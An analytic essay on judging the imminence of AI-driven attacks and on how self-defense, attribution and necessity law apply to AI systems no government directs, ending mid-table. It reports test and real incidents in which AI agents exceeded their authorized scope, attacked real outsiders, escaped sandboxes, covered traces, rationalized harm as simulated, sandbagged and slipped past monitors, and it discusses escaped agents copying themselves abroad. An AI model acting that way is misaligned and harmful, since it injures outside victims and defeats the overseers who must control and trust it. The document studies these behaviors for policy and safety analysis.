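A person who says that an AI system intends to attack may be describing an inner state. A bank robber has a plan in mind before acting on it, and an AI system might similarly contain a representation of a goal that steers what it does. The speaker may instead mean a stable pattern of goal-directed behavior. A system that finds a new route to the same result each time someone blocks the old one shows this pattern, whatever is happening inside it. Or "intends" may only be a useful way of predicting what the system will do, as when people predict a chess program's next move by saying that it wants to protect its queen. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behavior the intentional stance.

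An imminence judgment is a forecast about a particular attack, so a government can make one without settling whether the system has a mind. It needs to know that the system will act, against whom, and roughly when. A stable pattern of behavior can support that forecast if the conditions that trigger the pattern are present. Attributing intentions to the system helps only if predictions made that way have a good record. Predictions about chess programs can be checked against millions of games, but no one has observed an AI system start a war, so predictions about that have no comparable record.

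Inner states matter mainly as evidence about untested situations. Two systems might behave equally well in every test, one because it avoids harming people and the other because it recognizes tests. An investigator could tell which one to worry about only from a difference in their inner states. Walzer, in writing of manifest intent, and Huntsman, in writing of an aggressor poised to attack, both assume a human enemy, but people who depend on a power grid need to know whether an AI system is about to disable it, regardless of whether it "means" to.

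### Repeated tests

Researchers can measure a system's propensity, which is how often it behaves in a given way under given conditions, by running the same task many times and counting. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated computer networks. The models had to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, some of them aimed at real people and organizations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3 percent).

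In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. OpenAI adds that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible within the rules. This only partly explains why agents overstepped, because they also did so in other runs where they had everything they needed.

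AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in a simulation that could not touch live systems, again with the classifiers off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Unlike the two older models, which never asked for permission, Astra often asked first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

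OpenAI's own figures put the models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company's finding that Sol went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. Both rankings could be correct because the tests differed. Rates vary in other studies too. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports an AISI study of cheating, which AISI defines as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. Every model cheated at least sometimes, and Sol tried to in 12.6 percent of tests. Anthropic replayed the July attack on the software project from one point in the record. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays and three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent.

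| What the researchers counted | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with unsanctioned actions, open internet (AISI) | 21% | 3% | no figure |
| Completed out-of-scope attacks, simulation (AISI) | no figure | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Attempts to cheat on cyber tests (AISI) | no figure | 12.6% | no figure |
| Going beyond the authorized target (OpenAI) | no figure | 48% | 0% |
| Beginning the attack when replayed from one point (Anthropic) | 83% | no figure | no figure |

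Sol's rate runs from 3 to 48 percent across tests that count different things, so their results can't be meaningfully averaged. How likely Sol is to attack outsiders depends on the task, the tools, the instructions and what counts as an attack. A government worried about a foreign system would seldom know all four.

### When the system recognizes a test

A propensity measured in a test may not carry over to real use if the system can tell the two apart, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI have reported rates of it from 2 to 20.6 percent. AISI considers evaluation awareness the main limitation of its Astra result.

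Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Let a be the share of test runs in which a system recognizes the test, s the rate at which it attacks in those runs, and r the rate at which it attacks when it takes the situation for real. The test then measures

a × s + (1 − a) × r

Suppose the system attacks in 5 percent of situations it believes are real and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 20.6 percent of tests, researchers will measure an attack rate of about 4 percent, which is close to the true rate. If it recognizes 95 percent of tests, they will measure 0.25 percent, and the true rate will be twenty times what they report.

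The error can also go the other way, because a system might attack more freely when it concludes that nobody can get hurt. With r at 1 percent, s at 30 percent and a at 95 percent, the measured rate would be almost 29 percent. Something like this may have happened when Anthropic simulated one of its own incidents. Mythos 5 did serious harm in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did in about 30 percent. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about interpreting the 30 percent. Knowing that a system recognizes tests isn't enough to tell whether the tests make it look safer or more dangerous than it is.

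### Incidents outside the laboratory

Real incidents show that a behavior can occur outside a simulation. The best known involved Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into the company's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, but OpenAI did not recognize until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, by the blogger thezvi, treats this delay as a failure of supervision.

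That commentary describes the agents as stealing the answers to their test. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. That motive was not directed against Hugging Face. But before OpenAI identified the agents, an outsider who saw hundreds of them attacking together could easily have suspected a hostile government.

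Past incidents are a poor basis for estimating how often similar ones will happen. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and found three cases of unauthorized access to real systems. A fourth case was in records that search had missed. A wider search of 481 million records found no others as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would give a tiny and meaningless rate, because in most of those records the model probably had no opportunity or reason to attack anyone.

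The known cases also come from a narrow setting. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during hacking exercises in which a misconfiguration had left the internet accessible. The company found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, cooperated with other agents or concealed what they had done, and it thinks such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. AISI's case was worse in one respect, because the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone publicly challenged its code.

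### Written reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Investigators read it first because it is the closest thing to a statement of purpose. But it may be wrong about what drove the action, as Anthropic learned when it tried to explain one of its incidents.

Mythos 5 was given an exercise against a fictional company and told it had no internet access. It reached the real internet anyway and spent most of the run trying to publish a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems eventually installed. Throughout, it wrote that the internet was simulated. In July 2026 Anthropic therefore said its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed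 based only on what the model said.

Several experiments had changed the company's view. Researchers showed each piece of evidence from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5 without the surrounding record, and the copies classified 79 percent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only 1 percent of its actions. Researchers also paused the record at different points and asked whether the actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to the attack, it answered yes up to 88 percent of the time. At later points that rate fell almost to zero, although the evidence had grown stronger. The model also acknowledged possible harm 27 percent of the time when the question was presented as a private note that operators would not read, compared with 13 percent otherwise.

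When the model conceded a small chance of real harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56 percent of cases and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in 7 percent. A person who answered like this might be lying, rationalizing or confused. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, but concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward letting the task continue.

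AISI's follow-up study of its own incident supports the same conclusion. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that researchers edited the summary the model was working from to say that its target was a real person unconnected with the test. The attack rate did not fall. The model would agree that attacking was harmful and then attack. When its stated reasons were wrong about the target, they always described it as simulated.

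Editing the record and rerunning the model is more informative than reading the record alone, because it reveals what the behavior depends on. In Anthropic's incident, Mythos 5 attacked real systems, and stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference until researchers gave it unambiguous proof, which stopped it. Another model, Opus 4.7, had recognized that it was attacking a real company but assumed it was allowed to. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, a fact an operator could have stated in advance. These results are evidence about intention, understood as a pattern of behavior, and they don't require trusting the model's account of itself. However, when a rerun starts midway through an attack, the model may continue partly because the attack is already under way.

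Written reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra has better control over what it writes and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade detection, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI asked for evasion, so they show that Astra can evade monitoring but not whether it tends to do so unprompted. OpenAI found no hidden code in the reasoning and rates Astra as better aligned than Sol overall, meaning it more reliably does what its developers want. An outsider could still take less reassurance from a clean record of Astra's reasoning than from one of Sol's.

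A monitor can fail even when the model hides nothing. Anthropic tested an automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because, like the model, it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to read a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic uses one tool that turns this activity into a paragraph of English and another that measures how closely the activity resembles what usually precedes a particular word. If a model writes one thing while its internal activity suggests another, the written account may be unreliable.

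Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a case from an early version of Mythos Preview, an earlier model. The model gave itself permission to edit a file that was off limits, then removed the traces and described this as tidying up. Internal features that researchers associate with concealment and strategic manipulation were active at the time, and the translation tool rendered the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". Looking inside a model helps most in cases like this, where its outward explanation is innocent. Anthropic said that such cover-ups were extremely rare and seemed to serve the user's task rather than a separate hidden goal.

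At best, interpretability is a fallible version of McMahan's imaginary detector of intentions. The translation tool can invent explanations, and the word-matching tool only produces scores for single words. A feature linked to concealment might also become active because the model is considering how its action will look, even if it does not want to hide it. Anthropic says the internal evidence in the malicious package case only weakly suggests that the model's statements did not match its internal state. The company still trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more, despite finding problems with both, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

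These tools also examine a model while it is running. If the model isn't working on anything connected with an attack, it may have no plan to find, although it might form one an hour later when it meets an obstacle. Similarly, leaders who have not yet decided how to use an AI program may have no intention to detect.

### More access than to any government, but for the developer

A developer can copy an AI system, put the copies in the same situation many times, change one detail, and count how often they attack. Historians cannot rerun human decisions this way, such as the Egyptian cabinet's discussions of May 1967. The measured attack rates are better evidence of future behavior than most of what governments know about each other, at least for situations close to those the developer has tried.

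A foreign government usually sees only what the developer publishes. AISI tests models under voluntary agreements with the companies, and METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents gives it wide access to records and staff, initially for eight weeks. A rival state has no such agreement and has good reason to doubt a company's favorable account of its own product. Unlike a human official, a model can be copied, so the rival could steal a copy and run its own tests. But testing the copy would not show what instructions, tools and tasks the developer will give the original.

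The results also go out of date. In Anthropic's simulated incident, the rate of serious harm fell from about 80 percent for Mythos 5 to about 30 percent for the models that followed it, so a foreign government relying on figures from earlier models could badly overestimate or underestimate the risk from current ones.

Anthropic had full access to its model, yet it admits that its tests before release gave no warning of misbehavior this severe, partly because it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. A long task on a real network is also hard to imitate in a one-day review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behavior of Mythos Preview appeared only once the company's staff were using it under monitoring, after a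 24-hour review meant to catch such problems.

### From a propensity to an attack about to happen

Suppose a developer gives its agents a million long tasks next month, and 1 in 100,000 puts an agent in a situation like AISI's simulation. If agents in that situation attack outsiders 30 percent of the time, the ten such tasks would produce three attacks on average, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. If only 1 task in 10 million creates such a situation, the chance falls to about 3 percent. The 30 percent comes from AISI's test, but nobody has published a reliable figure for how often the situation arises.

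The 97 percent might be high enough for Vergara's test, but nobody can say which agent will attack, whom, or on what day, so a state using O'Meara's version of the test could not identify a specific attack. The harm would also probably resemble that of the incidents so far, which involved stolen credentials and malicious code and fell far short of a grave use of force. It is unclear, too, whether something no government ordered could count as an armed attack.

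The record of a run in progress is much closer to the evidence needed to judge imminence. Mythos 5 settled on publishing a malicious package by about its 70th action and succeeded at around its 1,400th. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anyone reading the record during the run would have known early on what the agent was trying to do, how, and which obstacles remained, which is more than an observer can learn from troops at a border.

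Such a record still would not make the attack certain. Another Anthropic model broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realized they were real. In replays, the model continued on most attempts, which suggests that its stopping was partly luck. An operator could in principle run such replays during an attack to estimate how likely the agent was to go through with it, which military planners cannot do with an enemy army.

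But the operator has to be monitoring the system. AISI's agents had been overstepping since July 25 when unusual network traffic raised an alarm on July 28, and OpenAI took longer. A foreign government would have even less information and might have very little time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (December 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to gain control of a well-defended simulated network, down from 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The network had no human defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a configuration error helped them, so gaining control of a real network might take longer. The test also measured only what the models could do when told to attack, not whether they would choose to. Still, a foreign government would need to detect an attack, trace it to an AI system and decide on a response, possibly within a day.

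AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the alarm. Whoever has the best evidence that an agent is about to attack can normally also switch it off, and does not need a right of self-defense to do so. But if the agent copies itself to machines its developer does not control, the developer might be unable to stop it and would also lose the record that showed what the agent was about to do.

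## Whether self-defense covers an AI system that no government directs

Suppose an AI agent copies itself to rented servers in one country, beyond its developer's control, and from there disables hospital networks in another, causing patients to die. No government ordered this, and the developer never wanted it. The second country can disconnect its own hospitals, but it would need a legal justification for destroying servers abroad. Self-defense is the obvious one to try, although its rules developed around attackers who choose to attack.

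### An armed attack that nobody intended

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice distinguished armed attacks from lesser uses of force by their "scale and effects". Katie Johnston applies that idea to AI in International Law Studies' collection *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026). She argues that the definition of an armed attack has no subjective element, such as fault or intention. If a missile destroys a city, it does not matter under that definition whether a person or a machine launched it, or whether the launch was a mistake. The use of AI also doesn't make the attack more or less grave. Johnston expects other rules, especially those on which acts belong to a state, to settle many of the questions AI raises, and she doesn't think the law on force should change its standards in anticipation.

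Not all of the court's own judgments fit this view easily. In the 2003 *Oil Platforms* case, the court rejected an American claim of self-defense against Iran, partly because nobody had shown that a mine that damaged a ship had been laid with the specific intention of harming American vessels. Johnston's supporters could treat that passage as a point about evidence, but her opponents can cite it against her position.

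Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, asks a similar question about Article 2(4), which prohibits force in general, not only armed attacks. He reports that most writers on the subject think a state breaks this rule only if it intends to use force, though they can mean different things by "intends".

- If the rule requires a specific intent, the government breaks it only by hitting that power station.
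- If it requires a hostile intent toward a particular state, wrecking the wrong building in the rival country also counts.
- If a general intent to use force is enough, the government also breaks the rule when the software spreads to a neutral country and does its damage there.

None of these versions covers software that a government built only for spying and that accidentally crashed a hospital's computers. Buchan would drop the intent requirement altogether. His main historical example is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which happened because the pilots had an outdated map. China told the Security Council that the bombing was a blatant breach of international law "whether deliberate or not". But neither China nor the governments that supported it expressly cited Article 2(4), and Buchan concedes that they may have been objecting to American negligence.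 The example therefore at most suggests that a use of force need not be intentional.

Buchan has better evidence from recent government statements on cyber operations. None of the statements he surveyed makes intention a condition for breaking the rule, and Australia and New Zealand refer to effects that were "intended or reasonably expected". He also argues that, if intention were required, states that use unpredictable systems could escape responsibility by saying they had meant no harm, and their victims would struggle to prove otherwise.

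Buchan relies on causation to keep states from being responsible for everything that follows from their actions. The state's conduct must have caused the harm, and the connection must not be too remote. The United States, for example, has asked whether a cyber operation would "proximately result in" death, injury or significant destruction. The legal researcher Nuno Marques asks both whether the harm would have happened anyway and whether the connection was direct and foreseeable enough to justify holding the state responsible. His example is Stuxnet, malware that was reportedly designed for specific industrial control systems but spread well beyond them. Marques thinks a government that releases such software should foresee that it may spread. He thinks governments should also foresee known methods of tampering with AI systems, so a government could not excuse itself merely because someone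 had fed its system false data.

After the incidents of 2026, a government that gave a capable hacking agent open internet access could hardly call an attack on outsiders unforeseeable. But Buchan and Marques both write about systems that states deploy. A system that escaped from a company raises the further question of whether a state has acted at all.

### Whether the act belongs to a state

In law, attribution refers to the rules for treating a person's or organization's conduct as the conduct of a state. Buchan separates attribution from causation. A court must first establish that the state acted and then determine what its act caused.

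If an army or an intelligence agency deploys an AI system, the deployment is automatically the state's act, even if the officers disobeyed their instructions. The state therefore remains responsible for a military AI agent that runs out of control, although nobody in the government chose the target.

The rules for attributing a private company's conduct to a state are much stricter. The conduct generally counts as the state's only if the state directs or controls it, or later adopts it as its own. Buying a company's products isn't enough, so the Pentagon's contracts with AI developers would not make an escaped commercial agent's actions those of the United States. *Cyber Operations, Artificial Intelligence and the Law of State Responsibility*, an overview by the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva, warns that states may avoid responsibility for harmful AI operations that they finance or benefit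 from.

A state can still be responsible for its own failures. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* considers states that develop or buy a military system without making sure it will comply with international law. It also considers the responsibility a state may bear in connection with private actors' conduct. But failing to control a company is a different wrong from attacking another country and doesn't by itself entitle the victim to respond with force.

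If no state is behind the attack, the victim has to argue that Article 51 covers attacks by others. The article does not specify who the attacker must be. The day after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Security Council recognized the right of self-defense without naming a state as the attacker. Yet in a 2004 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice described the right as applying when one state attacks another. Governments that favor the broader reading have had organized groups of people in mind. Including an escaped AI system would extend that reading further, because the only people connected with the attack might be engineers trying to stop it.

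### Force on the host state's territory

Even if an escaped system can commit an armed attack, the servers it runs on are in a country that has attacked nobody. The disputed "unwilling or unable" doctrine would permit force there if the host government will not or cannot deal with the threat. Terranova's *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* traces this reasoning through South Africa's operations in Zambia in 1980, Israel's in Lebanon in 1981, Turkey's in Iraq in 1996 and the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011.

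Terranova's main concern is the word "unable". Writers who have tried to define it ask whether the host government investigates attacks launched from its territory, arrests those responsible and has the resources to stop them. Terranova expects armed groups to acquire AI weapons that many governments will be unable to counter. The poorest countries would then be the most exposed to foreign strikes, through no fault of their own. She considers several remedies and prefers to drop "unable" from the doctrine, so that a victim could use force only if the host was unwilling to act.

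Terranova writes about people who use AI, but the problem is worse when an AI system acts alone. There would be nobody in the host country to arrest. A small country might host a single rented server running a copy of the agent without any official knowing about it. If the agent could move between countries within minutes, each new host would briefly be "unable" to stop it, and the victim would gain a claim to use force in one country after another. Under Terranova's proposal, the victim would have no such claim until a host had been told about the server and refused to disconnect it.

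The host government might refuse because it distrusts the evidence, or because the server belongs to a data center that the country's banks also rely on. It would then be weighing one real danger against another, which is quite different from sheltering terrorists. An outside government would have to be very sure of its facts before treating the refusal as permission to strike.

### The Medicare intrusion

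In a much milder real case, an OpenAI agent intruded into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The intrusion was disclosed to the Australian government in September.

Unauthorized access to a portal is not an armed attack. Buchan notes that a growing number of states would treat a cyber operation as force if it did damage comparable to that of a conventional attack, which might include disabling networks or deleting data. But he finds that states do not regard even planting attack-capable software in another country's networks as a use of force, and getting into a portal to look at records would be less serious than that. The question would be much harder if an agent erased patients' records across the country, so that hospitals could not treat people safely.

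Australia's case for self-defense would also have failed on other grounds. OpenAI is a private company, and nothing suggests that the American government directed the agent. The intrusion was also long over by September. On O'Meara's reasoning, Australia could have used force by then only against a new, imminent attack.

The intrusion does raise other duties. The International Court of Justice stated in 1949 that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. The second edition of the Tallinn Manual applies this duty, known as due diligence, to cyber operations, although not every government accepts that it is binding in that context. Because the duty covers only what a state knowingly allows, the United States could hardly have breached it in June if it was unaware of the agent. If it now allowed similar tests to continue without better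 controls and another Australian system suffered serious harm, it would have a harder time claiming ignorance.

Silja Vöneky, a German law professor interviewed in Sonntagsblatt's *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky*, thinks states' duties begin earlier. She argues that human rights law requires states to protect the right to life as well as respect it, so they must reduce massive risks even when the probability is low or unclear. Governments would therefore have to regulate AI developers without waiting for proof that an attack is coming. Vöneky also points out that nobody has adequately settled whether the company, its government or both would pay for serious cross-border harm, and that AI lacks the kind of international treaty that covers other high-risk technologies. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, likewise treat AI companies' warnings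 as a reason for urgent international efforts to regulate the technology.

Victims might also sue the developer. Mondaq's *Frontier AI Meets Frontier Cyberlaw* proposes using the American doctrine on abnormally dangerous activities, which makes whoever carries on such an activity pay for the harm even if they were careful. A court would consider how great the risk was, whether care could have eliminated it, and whether the activity was common. A victim would not need to show what the agent or its developer intended. But the doctrine concerns compensation and would not give a government a way to stop the next intrusion.

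### When an undecided attack would be imminent

Suppose Australia learns that another AI agent may do something far worse. Legal readings of imminence all concern what an attacker is about to do or has committed itself to doing. When nobody has decided on an attack, a government needs another basis for saying that one is coming. It could compare the agent to an armed group or a natural hazard.

Like an armed group, the agent can operate from a country that does not control it, choose among targets, hide, and try again after a failure. The comparison would let a government use existing law, including Bethlehem's factors and the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. A record of earlier attacks could then support a claim that more were coming.

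But an armed group's record helps predict future attacks because the same people, with the same enemies, are likely to attack again. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no quarrel with the company. An agent's record also goes out of date whenever its developer replaces the model. And a group usually has leaders who can be deterred or agree to a ceasefire, whereas threatening an agent might have no effect.

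The comparison would also make attacks imminent in too many places. If a model's tendency to attack outsiders made an attack imminent, that would be true wherever someone ran the model with similar tools, which might include Australian companies. The Australian government would then face an imminent attack from Sydney as well as from California, though it would presumably respond to the one from Sydney by telling the company to change its settings. Critics of the Bethlehem Principles feared that a few declared enemies could be treated as a permanently imminent threat, and this reasoning would extend that treatment to every country where the product has customers.

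A flood can be imminent even though nobody planned it. Hydrologists can see a river rising upstream and predict when the water will reach a town. A government could describe an AI agent's progress in a similar way. If the agent had obtained working passwords for a power grid, was testing the controls and had just failed in its latest attempt to open the circuit breakers, engineers could reasonably say from that activity alone that a blackout was imminent.

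This comparison is weaker for forecasting than it looks. Hydrologists have decades of measurements, while the record of similar AI agents is short. A river also doesn't behave differently when someone installs a gauge, but an AI system may change what it does if it recognizes that it is being tested or watched. It may also look for a way around a new defense.

The more basic legal difficulty is that self-defense requires an armed attack. If an upstream country's dam is about to burst, its neighbor has no right of self-defense against the flood, because it has not suffered an armed attack and cannot claim one is coming. The more an AI system resembles a natural hazard, the easier it is to call the danger imminent without proving intention, but the harder it is to bring that danger under Article 51. Johnston argues that an attack need not be intended, but the victim would still have to show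 that what it faces is an attack.

An AI system that no government directs is more like a failing dam than a river in flood, because a dam has an operator. A country downstream would first ask the operator to lower the water, then ask the operator's government to make it do so. The country would have a much better argument for acting itself if the operator had lost control of the gates and the wall was visibly cracking. For an AI system, the equivalent would be an attack already in progress, aimed at an identified target, that neither the developer nor the host government could stop. A published rate of misbehavior in laboratory tests would show only that the system was badly built.

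### Necessity, and whether force would work

If the developer can switch the system off, force is unnecessary, and the victim has to ask the developer to do so before using force. The hotline for AI accidents and emergencies that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 could help with such requests. In *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, Lee (2026) considers such emergency arrangements essential because comprehensive regulation could take years. A government that bombed a data center without using an available channel would have trouble showing that it had no alternative.

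If the developer can't switch the system off, the victim may not be able to destroy it either. In a 2025 RAND analysis of responses to a catastrophic loss of control, Michael Vermeer considered extreme options: exploding nuclear weapons at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse would disable electronics, shutting down the global internet, and sending specialized AI systems to hunt the runaway one. He doubted they would work, and they could do enormous damage themselves. For example, a pulse strong enough to disable data centers would also disable hospitals.

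Conventional strikes run into simple arithmetic. Suppose the system has n copies, each in a different place, and a strike on any one of them has a 90 percent chance of success. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying every copy is

0.9ⁿ

If a strike has a 90 percent chance of destroying any one copy of the system, the chance of destroying every copy is about 59 percent with 5 copies, about 12 percent with 20, and about half of 1 percent with 50. These figures assume that the attacker knows where all the copies are, and a single surviving copy might be able to make more. The attacker's odds are better if the system is so large that only a few data centers in the world can run it, because destroying those data centers could disable it even if copies of its files survived elsewhere.

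A government might therefore have its best chance of success while the system was still in one building. The developer would usually still have control then, so force would be hardest to justify. This resembles the last-window problem with weapons programs, except that the developer may want the system stopped as much as the victim does.

### Who a strike on a data center would harm

Even effective force must be proportionate. If the agent has stolen passwords and planted malicious code, as in the incidents of 2026, killing technicians to stop it would be grossly excessive. If it is shutting down hospitals across a continent, much more destructive measures could be proportionate, provided they would work.

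Any strike would also have to satisfy the law of armed conflict, which protects civilian objects. A building becomes a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. In an ordinary war, a state can argue that a commercial data center serves the enemy's armed forces, but that argument is unavailable when the host country's army has done nothing and the data center happens to be running a runaway program. The attacker would have to claim that the program itself was the enemy, and existing law has not settled whether a program can be one.

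In 2026, during the war with Iran, strikes hit commercial data centers in the Gulf. Cloud customers rarely know which building holds their data, so people far from a strike may unexpectedly lose access to a bank or a clinic. Large companies may have backups in another region, but smaller customers may not have paid for them. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) point out in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine how much danger civilians face once a war begins. A host government could reduce that danger by keeping experimental AI work away from the buildings that run essential services.

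Backups that keep a company's network running after any single failure could also keep a runaway AI system running, making it harder to stop the system by destroying one site. A state that struck such a site in self-defense could then cause widespread harm to civilians without ending the system's attack, in which case the strike would fail the tests of both necessity and proportionality.

### Countermeasures and the plea of necessity

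A government that cannot claim self-defense may still be allowed to take steps that would normally break international law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility.

| Ground for acting | What the government must show | Whether it permits force |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defense | An armed attack, or on the wider view an imminent one | Yes, if necessary and proportionate |
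| Countermeasures | That the other state has broken an international obligation | No |
| Plea of necessity | A grave and imminent peril to an essential interest, with no other way to protect it | Not for aggression; lawyers dispute smaller uses of force |

Countermeasures are acts a state takes against another state that has broken the law, to persuade it to comply. If the United States had breached its duty of due diligence, for example, Australia might suspend an obligation it owed the United States under a trade agreement. It might also break into an American server and delete the agent, if the operation did little other damage. Some governments, including Britain's, doubt that such an intrusion would break any rule on sovereignty. Australia would normally have to ask the United States to comply before taking countermeasures, though it could act sooner if its rights were in urgent danger.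 Its response would also have to be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible.

Countermeasures are allowed only against a state that has committed a wrong, so they are unavailable if the American government did everything it reasonably could. The plea of necessity, which is separate from the necessity condition for self-defense, does not require anyone to have done wrong. A government that invokes it must show that its action is the only way to protect an essential interest, such as its population's health or its power supply, and that the action won't seriously damage an essential interest of another state. It cannot use the plea if it helped to cause the danger.

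Necessity suits an AI system that nobody directs better than self-defense does, because it requires an imminent peril but not an attacker. Hungary pleaded necessity in the Danube dams case and lost, partly because the environmental harm it feared was uncertain and it had other ways to deal with it. A government that feared an AI system would have to make a stronger case on both points, even though experts understand AI less well than they understand rivers.

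One of the International Law Commission's examples is the *Torrey Canyon*, an oil tanker registered in Liberia that ran aground in 1967 off the English coast, just outside British waters. After attempts to salvage the ship failed, the British government bombed it to burn off the remaining oil, and no country protested. Bombing a wrecked tanker in international waters is very different from attacking a working, staffed data center in another country. But if an AI agent was minutes from shutting down a country's power grid and nobody answered its government's calls, that government could use the same reasoning to justify cutting an undersea cable or remotely disabling a foreign server.

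## Acting early without force

A government that disables a foreign server at the last minute has to justify what would normally be a breach of international law. It needs no such justification to make its own AI developers slow down or to persuade a rival to admit inspectors, and it can take these steps months earlier, on much weaker evidence.

### Why weaker evidence can be enough

In the earlier example of 1,000 suspected projects, a fairly good warning sign appeared at 116 of them, and 98 of those were harmless. A government that bombed all 116 would destroy 98 harmless projects and kill people who had threatened nobody. Sending inspectors to all 116 on the same evidence would also be a mistake in 98 cases, but each mistake would only waste a visit. Because inspection kills nobody, it does not raise the question of who is liable to attack, and the expected-harm rule sets a far lower threshold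 for it.

A government can undo most peaceful measures. If pausing a training run turns out to be a mistake, the company can restart the run. During the pause, analysts may find a second, independent sign that changes their estimate of the threat.

Regulation and pauses often bind whoever adopts them, so they are poor pretexts for harming a rival. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, a government that restrained its own developers has mostly hurt itself. But some peaceful measures do restrict a rival. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that on November 16 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and that two Chinese ministries objected. Such controls need less evidence than an air strike, but they don't reassure the country they target.

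### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may have no time to prepare.

Acting too soon has drawbacks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for speed before rejecting the race. Well-behaved AGI could cure diseases and raise living standards, and delay would postpone those benefits. Slower development may also slow safety research, because researchers need capable systems to study and may eventually use them as assistants. An early rule can also target the wrong thing. For example, a limit on chips would do little to restrain a developer that found a more efficient algorithm. And a pause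 can be hard to reverse fully, since a company that restarts after six months may never regain its lead.

That last worry leads supporters of racing to treat the choice as a prisoner's dilemma. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustration, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side then does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this view badly understates the catastrophic risks that racing creates, including preventive war. To see how much this could matter, suppose each side that races adds a risk that lowers both sides' payoffs by 1.5.

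| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A: 3, B: 3 | A: −1.5, B: 2.5 |
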